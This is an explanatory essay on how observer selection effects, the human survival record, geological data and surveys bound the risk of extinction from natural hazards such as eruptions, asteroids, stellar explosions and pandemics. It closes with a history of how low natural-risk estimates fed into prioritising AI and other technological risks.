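If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find that it has survived at least that long, whether its risk of extinction was high or low. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the data.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied this idea to the geological record. An "anthropic shadow" is the range of past catastrophes that people cannot find because nobody would be alive to find them. The paper's simplest example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and leaves humans a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

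On 1,000 planets like the Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. They would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, leaving 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

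By their account, the bias affects a hazard if it could have destroyed humans or their ancestors and if its frequency is uncertain and estimated mostly from traces on Earth. For example, if an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit in the past million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so the absence of such a crater is only weak evidence that these impacts are rare.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the asteroid surveys, because telescopes count objects that could hit in the future, and those objects exist whether or not earlier ones killed anybody. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledged that direct searches had become more important than craters for estimating impact risk. The problem applies fully to the survival record, which consists only of the fact that humans did not die out.

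### Four models of how observers arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the bias. They assumed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, it had to take a further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before it could study its own past. They recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which humans took this step before dying out. The size of the correction depends on how the step happens, so they tried four models of it.

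In the simplest model, humans have the same chance of taking the step every year. The bias is then small, however low that chance is. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 a year. The stricter bound rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The paper explains this surprising result with an example. Suppose that a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and would need a million years on average to produce observers. Very few such species would produce observers, and those that did would do so early, after about 1,000 years on average. Their observers would look back on a very short history, so humanity's record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

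In another model, the step becomes more likely over time, as it might if growing populations produced more inventions. Yet another model requires several steps in sequence. With two steps, or a moderate rise in the chance, typical observers in the same dangerous conditions would still find a record of only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe only when the chance rises very steeply or there are many steps. The team looked for settings at which a species with an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would expect to find a record of about 200,000 years. One that worked had 16 steps and, by the paper's figures, gave observers less than a one in a trillion chance of emerging within 10,000 years.

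In the most extreme model, observers take a fixed time τ to emerge. The likelihood becomes exp(−m(t − τ)), so only the years since observers emerged count as evidence. If they emerged after 190,000 years, a record of 200,000 years provides only 10,000 years of evidence. The bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 is then about 1 in 4,300 a year, or more than 2 per cent a century. If they emerged only just now, the record sets no upper bound on the risk.

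### Is the fixed-time model implausible?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected the fixed-time model because they thought it overconfident to rule out observers emerging early. For an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and observers that always need 200,000 years to emerge, they put humanity's chance of lasting long enough at 1 in 200 million, although exp(−20) is nearer to 1 in 500 million. They argued that anyone who accepts such unlikely survival should also allow that humans might develop science unusually quickly. It would be overconfident to put the odds of that below 1 in 200 million.

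A small change to the model shows that an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year is believable only if it is almost impossible for a species to develop science early. Suppose that a species usually needs 200,000 years to develop science but has a one in a million chance of doing so in 20,000. At that extinction rate, about 14 per cent of species last 20,000 years, while only about 2 in a billion last 200,000. More than 98 per cent of observers would then belong to species that developed science early, and a record as long as ours would be rare.

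The argument is weaker for rates closer to the bound. At 1 in 20,000 a year, or 0.5 per cent a century, a species has about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 100,000 years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 200,000. Suppose a species takes either 100,000 or 200,000 years to develop science. If the chance of the shorter time is 1 in 1,000, about 87 per cent of observers will still find a record of 200,000 years, so the record is hardly evidence against this rate. For that share to fall to 10 per cent, the chance of the shorter time would have to be about 6 per cent, and nobody knows whether it was that high.

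The archaeological evidence does not settle this. According to the paper, art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of one important step varied by more than 100,000 years. But the paper's strictest definition of an observer is a species that can date its own fossils, and the communities that started early did not reach that point tens of thousands of years before everyone else. Their early start therefore does not show how much sooner science could have developed.

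Arden Koehler raised this problem with Ord in the 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. She asked whether a species with a much shorter history would have had time to become intelligent enough to pose the question. Ord replied that this was where the theory became complicated. He said that none of his book's arguments relied on a theory of observer selection, but that certain theories, if true, might undermine some of its claims.

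### Using the Earth's formation date instead

The Earth's past is almost the only evidence about some imaginable catastrophes. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state and could collapse into a lower one. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Astronomers could not see it before it reached Earth, because its light would arrive at the same moment.

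In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) set an upper limit on how often such events occur, without relying on the Earth's survival. If these events were common, almost all civilisations would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe reached their region. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when many habitable planets were already old.

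Tegmark and Bostrom started with another team's estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They multiplied the number for each date by exp(−date/τ), the chance that a region of space would have escaped destruction until then, where τ is the average time between catastrophes. From these weighted numbers, they calculated the share of observers who should live on a planet that formed when Earth did or later. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because if the catastrophe rate is constant, that delay reduces the numbers of surviving early and late planets by the same proportion.

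If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. At 1.1 billion years, the share would fall to 0.1 per cent. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years, which means a risk below about 1 in 10 million per century. They thought their simplifying assumptions, such as a constant rate, could change the exact figure but not the conclusion.

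This bound is thousands of times tighter than the 2019 bound from the human survival record, but it applies only to natural events that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. It cannot replace the 2019 bound because it excludes events such as an impact that killed every human but spared bacteria. It also excludes disasters that depend on human technology, such as engineered microorganisms.

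### Is there a shadow at all?

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that correcting for survivorship is a mistake. On this view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and a long history without extinction is evidence that extinction is unlikely, even though people could not have found evidence of their own extinction.

The eruption example shows why if it is extended from one period of a million years to 22. Geologists find two eruptions, neither of them fatal, so the observed frequency is 1 in 11. The reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues suggests that the true chance might be 1 in 2. If it were, people who had survived all 22 periods would indeed typically find about two eruptions. But with eruptions that common and that deadly, people would almost never survive that long. The combined evidence of survival and two eruptions is about 5,000 times more probable if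 the chance is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2, so the observed frequency is still the best estimate.

Thomas finds the same error in the 2019 paper. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it for granted that humans had become observers, and then asked what else the long record showed. But the existence of observers is also evidence. The full evidence is that humans have lasted t years and became observers at some point within them, and its probability is

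F(t) × exp(−mt)

Here F(t) is the chance that a species that survives for t years becomes an observer in that time. It is the same for every extinction rate, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rates. The original bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 therefore hold under all four models. If observers need 200,000 years to develop, their existence shows that humans survived that long, which would be very unlikely at a high extinction rate.

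The same correction changes the Tegmark and Bostrom result. Thomas calculates that if the survival time is the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, the average interval between catastrophes is at least 4.5 billion years at the 95 per cent confidence level. Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious method gave 2.5 billion years, and with either figure the risk in any one century is negligible.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar argument with an imaginary planet. The colour of the planet's sky does not change the relevant probabilities, so the inhabitants should keep their simple estimate of how often catastrophes happen. The post concludes that any anthropic shadow must come from the fact that observers have necessarily survived.

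Thomas tests that remaining possibility by imagining a Martian called Jill, who faces no danger from the Earth's volcanoes. Jill could have found the Earth dead, but she finds that humans have survived, and she can clearly treat this as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human called Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history. Their knowledge differs only about their own identities, and Thomas argues that this difference has no bearing on the volcanoes.

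Not everyone will accept this, because philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence. The disagreement matters most if the universe contains very many planets. Even at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, about one species in 500 million would last 200,000 years. With enough planets, some observers would exist whatever the extinction rate, and under the fixed-time model all of them would find a long record. If people reason only from what observers in general would find, a long record is not evidence about the rate. If they also treat the survival of people on this particular planet as evidence, they can conclude that the rate is probably low. Thomas takes the latter view, but acknowledges that the principles behind it are controversial.

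In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and thinks people may be underestimating the rate of natural catastrophes. In most plausible cases, Turchin expects a higher rate to shorten the time Earth will remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin is more concerned that a sterilising catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it.

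The fossil cross-checks avoid much of this dispute, because people would be here to study extinct mammals whether those species had lasted ten thousand years or ten million. If the natural extinction risk for humans were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be more than 50 times the highest estimate for mammals. Humans are unusual, but their large population and wide range give little reason to think they are unusually vulnerable.

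### Risks that have grown

The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or declined. Ord thinks natural risks have, if anything, declined. For about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, people lived only in Africa, where a change in the continent's climate might have threatened them all. People now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. Baum objects that modern civilisation may have become more vulnerable in other ways.

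The survival record could not reveal a recent increase in natural risk. Suppose a new danger appeared 1,000 years ago and has carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year since. That is about 1 per cent a century, almost nine times the bound of 1 in 870. The chance that it would have killed everyone by now is about 10 per cent, so humanity's survival is weak evidence against it.

If human activity has made a natural risk worse, the survival record can still show how much the risk must have grown to reach a given level. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave the example of disease, which modern travel can spread much further than before. Someone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14. If the bound from the whole genus *Homo* is right, they would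 have to have multiplied it by at least 870.

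## Did other natural risks fall too, and are they still natural?

Astronomers lowered the estimated risk from asteroids by finding individual asteroids and calculating their paths over the next hundred years. Geologists can map volcanoes and watch for signs of unrest, but they cannot rule out an eruption fifty years from now. Viruses that might start a pandemic are even harder to list, because they keep evolving. For these hazards, the best estimate for the coming century is still a long-run average, and for the largest eruptions that estimate has risen.

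### Super-eruptions now look more frequent

A super-eruption throws out at least 1,000 gigatonnes of material, which is about 1,000 cubic kilometres of loose ash or 400 of solid rock. Volcanologists call this magnitude 8, and each step up the scale is ten times the mass. The main danger to people far away is sulphur gas, which forms fine droplets in the stratosphere that dim sunlight for months or years. Harvests could fail across much of the world, as they could after a large asteroid impact.

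Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, listed 42 such eruptions from the past 36 million years. They estimated that between 1.4 and 22 occur every million years. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, concluded that they are much more common:

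| Estimate | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues, lowest rate | 714,000 years | 1 in 7,100 |
| Mason and colleagues, highest rate | 45,000 years | 1 in 450 |
| Rougier and colleagues, best estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Rougier and colleagues, 95% range | 5,200 to 48,000 years | 1 in 52 to 1 in 480 |

By the new best estimate, a super-eruption is about 35 times as likely in an average century as an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre was thought to be before the surveys.

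Most of the change comes from counting over a shorter period. Over millions of years, erosion removes volcanic deposits, later rock buries them, and mountain-building deforms them until they are unrecognizable, so a list that goes back 36 million years must have large gaps. Rougier and colleagues used only the past 100,000 years. Geologists know of four eruptions of magnitude 8 or more in that period, at Toba in Indonesia, Oruanui in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala, an average of one every 25,000 years.

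The shorter record has gaps too. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists find them all, the running total should rise in a straight line. In the database that Rougier and colleagues used, the line gets steeper towards the present because older eruptions are more likely to be missing. For smaller eruptions, the team therefore kept only the recent period when the total rose in a straight line, mostly the past 2,000 years. They then fitted a smooth curve relating size to frequency. The database has four eruptions near magnitude 8, but the curve implied about three times as many, so perhaps eight more have yet to be identified.

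The team also corrected for volcanologists' habit of rounding magnitudes to whole numbers. The corrections sometimes made eruptions look less frequent. The team put the interval between eruptions of magnitude 7 or more at 1,200 years, while most earlier estimates were around 400.

The figure of 17,000 years is still weakly supported, because it depends on a handful of large eruptions and on the assumption that they follow the same pattern as smaller ones. If super-eruptions have a different cause, smaller eruptions are weak evidence of how often they happen. The rate may also vary over millions of years, in which case Mason and colleagues could be right about the long-term average, but the recent rate is the better guide to the next hundred years.

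More frequent super-eruptions do not imply a higher risk of extinction, because the more often they happened, the less deadly the average one must have been for humans to survive. At one every 17,000 years, about 12 should have happened in the 200,000 years that humans have existed. If each had carried more than a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, humans would have had less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving them all. Over the two million years of the genus *Homo* there should have been nearly 120, and by the same reasoning the chance of extinction from each was at most about 2 per cent.

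### What Toba did to the people who lived through it

The eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that humans have ever experienced. At magnitude 9.1, it threw out more than ten times as much material as the smallest super-eruption. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it had caused a volcanic winter and cut the human population to a small remnant. Some climate models seemed to support this, showing average cooling of 8 to 17°C.

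Later evidence has gone against the idea. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in northern India before and after the eruption. Little, writing for History.com, describes similar finds from South Africa and Ethiopia, where people adapted to the changed conditions. At two South African sites they improved their tools, and the improvements lasted for thousands of years. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, endorses a 2018 paper that called the catastrophe hypothesis "falsified".

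Most climate records from the period average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, filled much of this gap using mud from Lake Chala in eastern Africa. A dark layer forms in the mud each rainy season and a light one each dry season, when cool, windy weather stirs the water and microscopic algae bloom. The team found a layer of Toba ash only 0.3 millimetres thick. For about 260 years before it, the climate was so wet that few clear light layers formed. Just above the ash is a thick light layer, which indicates an unusually cool dry season, and then a faint dark one, which indicates poor rains. By the third year the rainy seasons had recovered. The team concluded that Toba caused modest cooling and a sharp drought that lasted less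 than two years.

Lake Chala is a single site, and people elsewhere may have fared worse. Estimates of how much sulphur Toba released range from 100 million to 9,000 million tonnes. Scientists also disagree about whether the eruption was a single event. Park and colleagues cite evidence that the ash came out over 9 to 14 days, whereas *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* argues for about six eruptions over some 10,000 years.

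Toba is less reassuring about a similar eruption now, because most people and most farmland are in the northern hemisphere, which cooled more in simulations. The Conversation's *When an ancient volcanic supereruption caused sudden cooling early humans got lucky* reports that the northern hemisphere cooled by at least 4°C in these simulations, and some regions by as much as 10°C. Even with the largest release of sulphur, the southern hemisphere, including parts of Africa where early humans lived, was unlikely to cool by more than 4°C.

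### Preparing for eruptions

No one can rule out a large eruption or stop one, so work on volcanic risk focuses on warning and preparation. Rougier and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment which found that the benefits of a worldwide monitoring system would be at least ten times its cost, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times. The assessment used older, longer estimates of the interval between large eruptions, so the new, shorter estimate strengthens the case for monitoring.

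A much smaller eruption could also do worldwide damage if it happened in the wrong place. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, point out that essential infrastructure has clustered near some moderately active volcanoes. They identified seven danger points, including the shipping lanes of the Strait of Malacca and the chip factories of Taiwan. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed northern Europe's airspace, though it ejected only about a two-thousandth as much material as the smallest super-eruption. Such disruption is far from a global catastrophe, but Mani and colleagues worry that failures in one system could spread to others.

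Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, including large eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics and solar storms. They found no country well placed against all of them. Australia did best because it is isolated and grows a lot of food, but it would still depend on trade. The review recommends food reserves, national plans and international agreements made in advance. It also notes that some factories, such as paper mills and breweries, could switch to producing food. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* adds that about 60 per cent of the eruptions in one study of polar ice cores took place in the northern hemisphere, which also favours southern islands. Most of this literature relies on models and analogies because no modern society has been through a super-eruption.

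The largest volcanic events are flood basalts, outpourings of lava that have been linked to several mass extinctions. They happen once every 20 to 30 million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that they last for hundreds of thousands of years, so people would probably have a long time to respond. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone.

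### Exploding stars

A supernova is the explosion of a star, and a gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of intense radiation, often from a collapsing star. Radiation from a nearby supernova, or from a nearby burst pointed at the Earth, could destroy much of the ozone layer and expose living things to harmful sunlight. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of one dangerous event of either kind every 250 to 500 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used separate figures for the two, which add up to one every 63 million years. These estimates imply a chance per century of between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 630,000.

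Checking nearby stars for possible supernovae is the closest parallel to the asteroid surveys. Astronomers can see the massive stars near the Sun, and none close enough to do serious harm appears about to explode. They cannot make the same check for gamma-ray bursts, which can be dangerous from thousands of light years away. But both risks were already so small that ruling them out would hardly change the total natural extinction risk.

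### What past survival cannot test

Baum accepts that humanity's long history is good evidence against frequent hazards that nobody could survive. Stellar explosions are the only known natural hazard he puts in that class. For the others, the danger depends on how often the hazard occurs, how many people are exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. The natural frequency of most hazards has stayed roughly constant for 200,000 years, but exposure and vulnerability have changed enormously, mostly in the past few centuries.

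Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. In 1859 a huge burst of material from the Sun, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph systems. Researchers estimate that storms of that size occur once every 100, 150 or 500 years. Humans must therefore have lived through at least 400 of them, and perhaps 2,000, nearly always without harm. But that record can't be used to predict what a storm would do to power grids and satellites. Studies estimate that a repeat of the 1859 storm could cause up to trillions of dollars in damage, and that recovery could take several years. They do not suggest that civilisation would collapse, but Baum notes that nobody has studied the question directly. Tree rings and ice cores point to stronger storms in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994.

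A natural event could also set off a disaster that would be impossible without modern weapons. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counted seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an exploding asteroid prompted a military reaction. He sees no meaningful distinction between natural and human-made risk in such scenarios.

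Human activity has sometimes reduced a natural hazard. Our species has survived only one or two full cycles of ice age and warm period, and civilisation has survived none, so Baum thinks the past gives little assurance about the next ice age. But the greenhouse gas emissions that cause global warming are also likely to delay the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years, so that risk is almost gone for now.

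Baum also objects that the survival record concerns only extinction. A collapse of civilisation could do lasting harm even if many people lived through it. To compare the two outcomes, he defines a weight:

w = expected long-term loss from a collapse / expected long-term loss from extinction

w would be close to 0 if survivors always rebuilt quickly and close to 1 if they never did. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing a collapse and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. The possible collapse accounts for ten times as much expected loss as the possible extinction if w is 0.1, but only a tenth as much if w is 0.001. Baum does not estimate w, but considers it a mistake to assume it is close to 0.

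History puts only a loose limit on the risk of collapse. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, so the formula that gave an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for extinction gives 1 in 4,300 a year for the end of all civilisation, or just over 2 per cent a century. A worldwide industrial economy has existed for perhaps 200 years, so the bound on its collapse is 1 in 87 a year, which rules out very little.

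This criticism weakens the asteroid surveys less than the survival record, because the surveys count the asteroids themselves. Even if every impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre destroyed civilisation, the chance of that happening over the next century would be 1 in 120,000 on Ord's figures. The same worst-case assumption gives 1 in 170 for super-eruptions. If Baum is right that modern societies are fragile, the natural risk of collapse comes mainly from large eruptions, pandemics and solar storms, and no survey has lowered the estimated risk from any of these.

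### Pandemics in a connected world

For disease, the past may no longer be a reliable guide even to extinction risk. David Manheim, whose work Baum draws on, argued in 2018 that researchers had been too quick to treat the worst natural pandemics as rarer than engineered ones. They had reasoned that almost no such pandemics appear in the historical record, but Manheim objected that the record is biased and that the conditions that produced it no longer hold.

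A long history without a species-wide plague is compatible with a substantial risk of one today. Fifty thousand years ago, a virus that killed everyone it infected might have wiped out one band of hunter-gatherers and then died out for lack of anyone else to infect. Archaeologists would probably find no trace of it. The same virus could now reach every continent within days. Such a virus also has more chances to emerge now, because a larger population has more contact with wildlife, and crowded factory farms give animal diseases another route to people.

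Travel may also reduce some of the risk from disease. Isolated populations have little immunity to outside diseases, and *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* tests whether they suffer more as a result. In the worst example, the Americas, epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh. Robin Thompson, an epidemiologist at Oxford, told The Daily Beast, for *Stuck on a plane beside a sick person*, that frequent travel may lower the risk of a flu pandemic, since people who have had one strain are partly protected against related ones. But he thought travel had "almost certainly" raised the risk from completely new pathogens, which are the ones that concern Manheim.

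Researchers have better data on smaller pandemics, though they disagree about those too. *Estimated future mortality* (2023), a paper from the Center for Global Development, put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a University of Leeds review, concluded that this type of modelling gives unrealistically high odds for the worst events.

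To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could do this alone, but thinks that one might contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05 per cent chance, a hundred times lower, that one would cause extinction. These are guesses by a small, self-selected group.

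### Does calling a risk human-made answer the critics?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that if human activity has pushed a natural risk to more than twice what the survival bound allows, most of that risk must come from human circumstances.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a natural disease risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Their most cautious bound puts the risk from natural hazards at no more than 1 in 14,000 a year under the conditions our ancestors lived in, or about 7 per cent of the supposed risk. They would count the other 93 per cent as anthropogenic, because it exists only as a result of aeroplanes, cities and other modern conditions.

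This defence of the bound is sound. The bound was never meant to cover dangers that exist only in modern conditions, so such dangers don't refute it. Anyone who thinks that natural disease is now so dangerous also has to explain why the risk increased.

Manheim's argument suggests that the burden may not be heavy. If no disease could spread between scattered bands, the risk of extinction by disease was once close to zero, and almost any risk today would be many times higher. Recent history is too short to settle the matter, because regular contact between the Americas and the rest of the world began only about 500 years ago, and surviving that long rules out only risks above roughly 1 in 220 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a better reason to doubt a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is that no one has described a natural disease that could kill everyone.

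The reply to the claim that natural hazards are dangerous now mostly relabels the risk. In the usual sense, a virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer is a natural risk however it spreads afterwards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead count as natural only the risk that would remain without modern conditions. But such a pandemic needs both a virus and a way to spread, so removing air travel would eliminate most of the risk and removing the virus would eliminate all of it. Assigning 93 per cent of the risk to human activity is reasonable, but assigning all of it to nature would be equally reasonable.

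Whether a risk is labelled natural affects the totals but not the danger to people. ÓhÉigeartaigh classes natural pandemics as threats linked to human activity because human contact spreads them. Once solar storms and accidental wars are moved to that group too, the natural category contains little besides impacts, eruptions and exploding stars, so its total will be low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' reply also concerns only extinction, so it doesn't address Baum's point about collapse.

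Baum suggests that it may be best to drop the distinction between natural and human-caused risks altogether, partly because many precautions work against both. Food reserves, for example, would help after an eruption or a nuclear war. But dropping the distinction probably goes too far. The frequency of eruptions and impacts does not depend on how people live, and geologists and astronomers can estimate it from long records. New technologies have no comparable record. A hazard's origin therefore still matters for estimating how often it will strike, though it is little help in predicting how much damage will follow.

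### Harder to wipe out, easier to disrupt

Some of the changes since prehistory have made extinction less likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues deliberately ignored these changes because they wanted an upper limit, and the changes could only lower the true figure. People are far more numerous and widespread than they were. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of today's eight billion would leave eight million, within the range of common estimates for the human population just before farming began. Unlike their prehistoric ancestors, people can also develop vaccines, store food and build shelters, and they may be able to deflect an asteroid.

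Baum agrees that the risk may have fallen in some scenarios. His examples of fragility are mostly power grids, supply chains and trade, whose failure would be much more likely to cause a collapse than to kill everyone. Natural hazards could therefore threaten civilisation more than they used to and the species less.

The two dangers are connected, however, if survivors depend on skills or goods that a collapse would destroy. Baum imagines a future in which a catastrophe makes subsistence farming the only way to live, but nobody practises it any more. The world is far from that point, since hundreds of millions of people still work small farms. But many of them now rely on bought seed and fertiliser, and nobody has worked out how many could feed themselves without either through several years of failed summers.

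## How did low natural risk enter the case for putting AI first?

The people who first ranked asteroids and eruptions against AI were mostly philosophers and charity researchers. They cared mainly about extinction, for which estimates of natural risk are lowest, and about collapses from which civilisation would never recover. Their ranking is older than much of the evidence that now supports it. Nick Bostrom thought new technologies were more dangerous than nature in 2002, when astronomers had not yet found at least half of the large asteroids. Over the next twelve years, he and others began citing the asteroid surveys and the survival record as reasons to worry less about natural hazards, though they had separate reasons for worrying about AI.

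### Tenth place in 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed eleven kinds of sudden disaster that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth, roughly from what he thought most likely to least likely. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone will shut down came third. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people, came fourth. Natural disease was ninth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth, ahead of only runaway global warming. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts because they seemed too unlikely to kill everyone. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

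Bostrom ranked impacts so low because of their average rate, not because of the asteroid surveys, since he believed that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the hazardous bodies. Objects wider than a kilometre hit the Earth only about once in half a million years, and he thought that extinction would probably take an object 3 to 10 kilometres wide. According to Aird's (2020) database of published estimates, Bostrom's paper put the total chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, over no stated period.

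Bostrom also did not rely on humanity's long survival. He warned against inferring from it that life on Earth is resilient, since only survivors can make the inference. His worry about AI came from thinking about what a superintelligence might do. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

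In a 2006 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom himself argued that natural hazards were unlikely to end a species that had already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years.

### What experts guessed in 2008

The informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, which produced the estimates for natural pandemics mentioned earlier, also covered human-made disasters. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers for the chance of each before 2100:

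| Cause of death | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | 19% |

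The respondents thought AI and a natural pandemic were equally likely to kill a billion people, but that AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median estimates for the two outcomes were the same, which would imply that any disaster that killed a billion people would leave no survivors. For a natural pandemic, the medians imply that about one in a hundred disasters of that size would cause extinction. The comparison is rough because these are medians of separate answers.

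The organisers did not ask about asteroids, so the survey doesn't show how respondents ranked them. Pandemics were the only natural hazard on the form. A few respondents wrote in impacts as a risk they considered significant, and some supported better early detection of near-Earth objects. AI and nanotechnology weapons had the same median, so AI did not rank clearly above the other technologies.

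Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results cautiously. They had excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. Bostrom later cited the 19 per cent figure as an example of a typical estimate, but warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general.

### The argument takes shape in 2013

Bostrom made the argument from survival again in February 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), and added that studies of particular hazards, such as impacts and eruptions, supported the same conclusion. He now put the selection effect he had stressed in 2002 in a footnote, where he wrote that it weakened the argument "to some extent".

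Bostrom then turned to new technologies, which humans have "no track record of surviving", so their long history is no reason for optimism about these dangers. He concluded that most of the existential risk in the coming century probably came from human activity, and named advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence as likely sources. He did not rank AI above the other two, and acknowledged that nobody could give precise probabilities for any of them.

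Governments could already reduce some small risks directly, such as the risk from asteroids, but Bostrom thought it more important to prepare for the larger risks that would arise later in the century. He feared that any new research money would go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study, at the expense of subjects such as superintelligence. The asteroid risk fits that description well, though he did not single it out when raising this concern.

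The same paper gives a reason to distrust very small estimates. If scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a serious mistake may be greater than the risk they calculated. This matters little for asteroids, because the crater record limits how wrong the estimates can be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the surveys are worthless and that the risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres is still the old 1 in 6,000 a century. Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 would then rise only to about 1 in 100,000. Estimates of the risk from a technology that nobody has built could be far too high or far too low, because no similar record limits the error.

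### GiveWell and the "mostly solved" problem

In March 2013 the American charity evaluator GiveWell published a review of asteroid detection, which now appears under the name of its offshoot, Open Philanthropy (2013). GiveWell's staff asked whether donors should pay for more searching. They chose asteroids partly because the risk was unusually easy to measure. According to NASA, astronomers had already found all the largest asteroids and 93 per cent of those wider than a kilometre, so the remaining risk was small.

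The main opportunity for a donor was a space telescope that the B612 Foundation hoped to build for $450 million to search for asteroids wider than 140 metres. Finding 90 per cent of these by 2030 would have cost about $50 million a year, but the US government was spending about $20 million. GiveWell noted that NASA and Congress were still giving the problem attention. The review compared asteroids with nuclear war and climate change but did not discuss AI.

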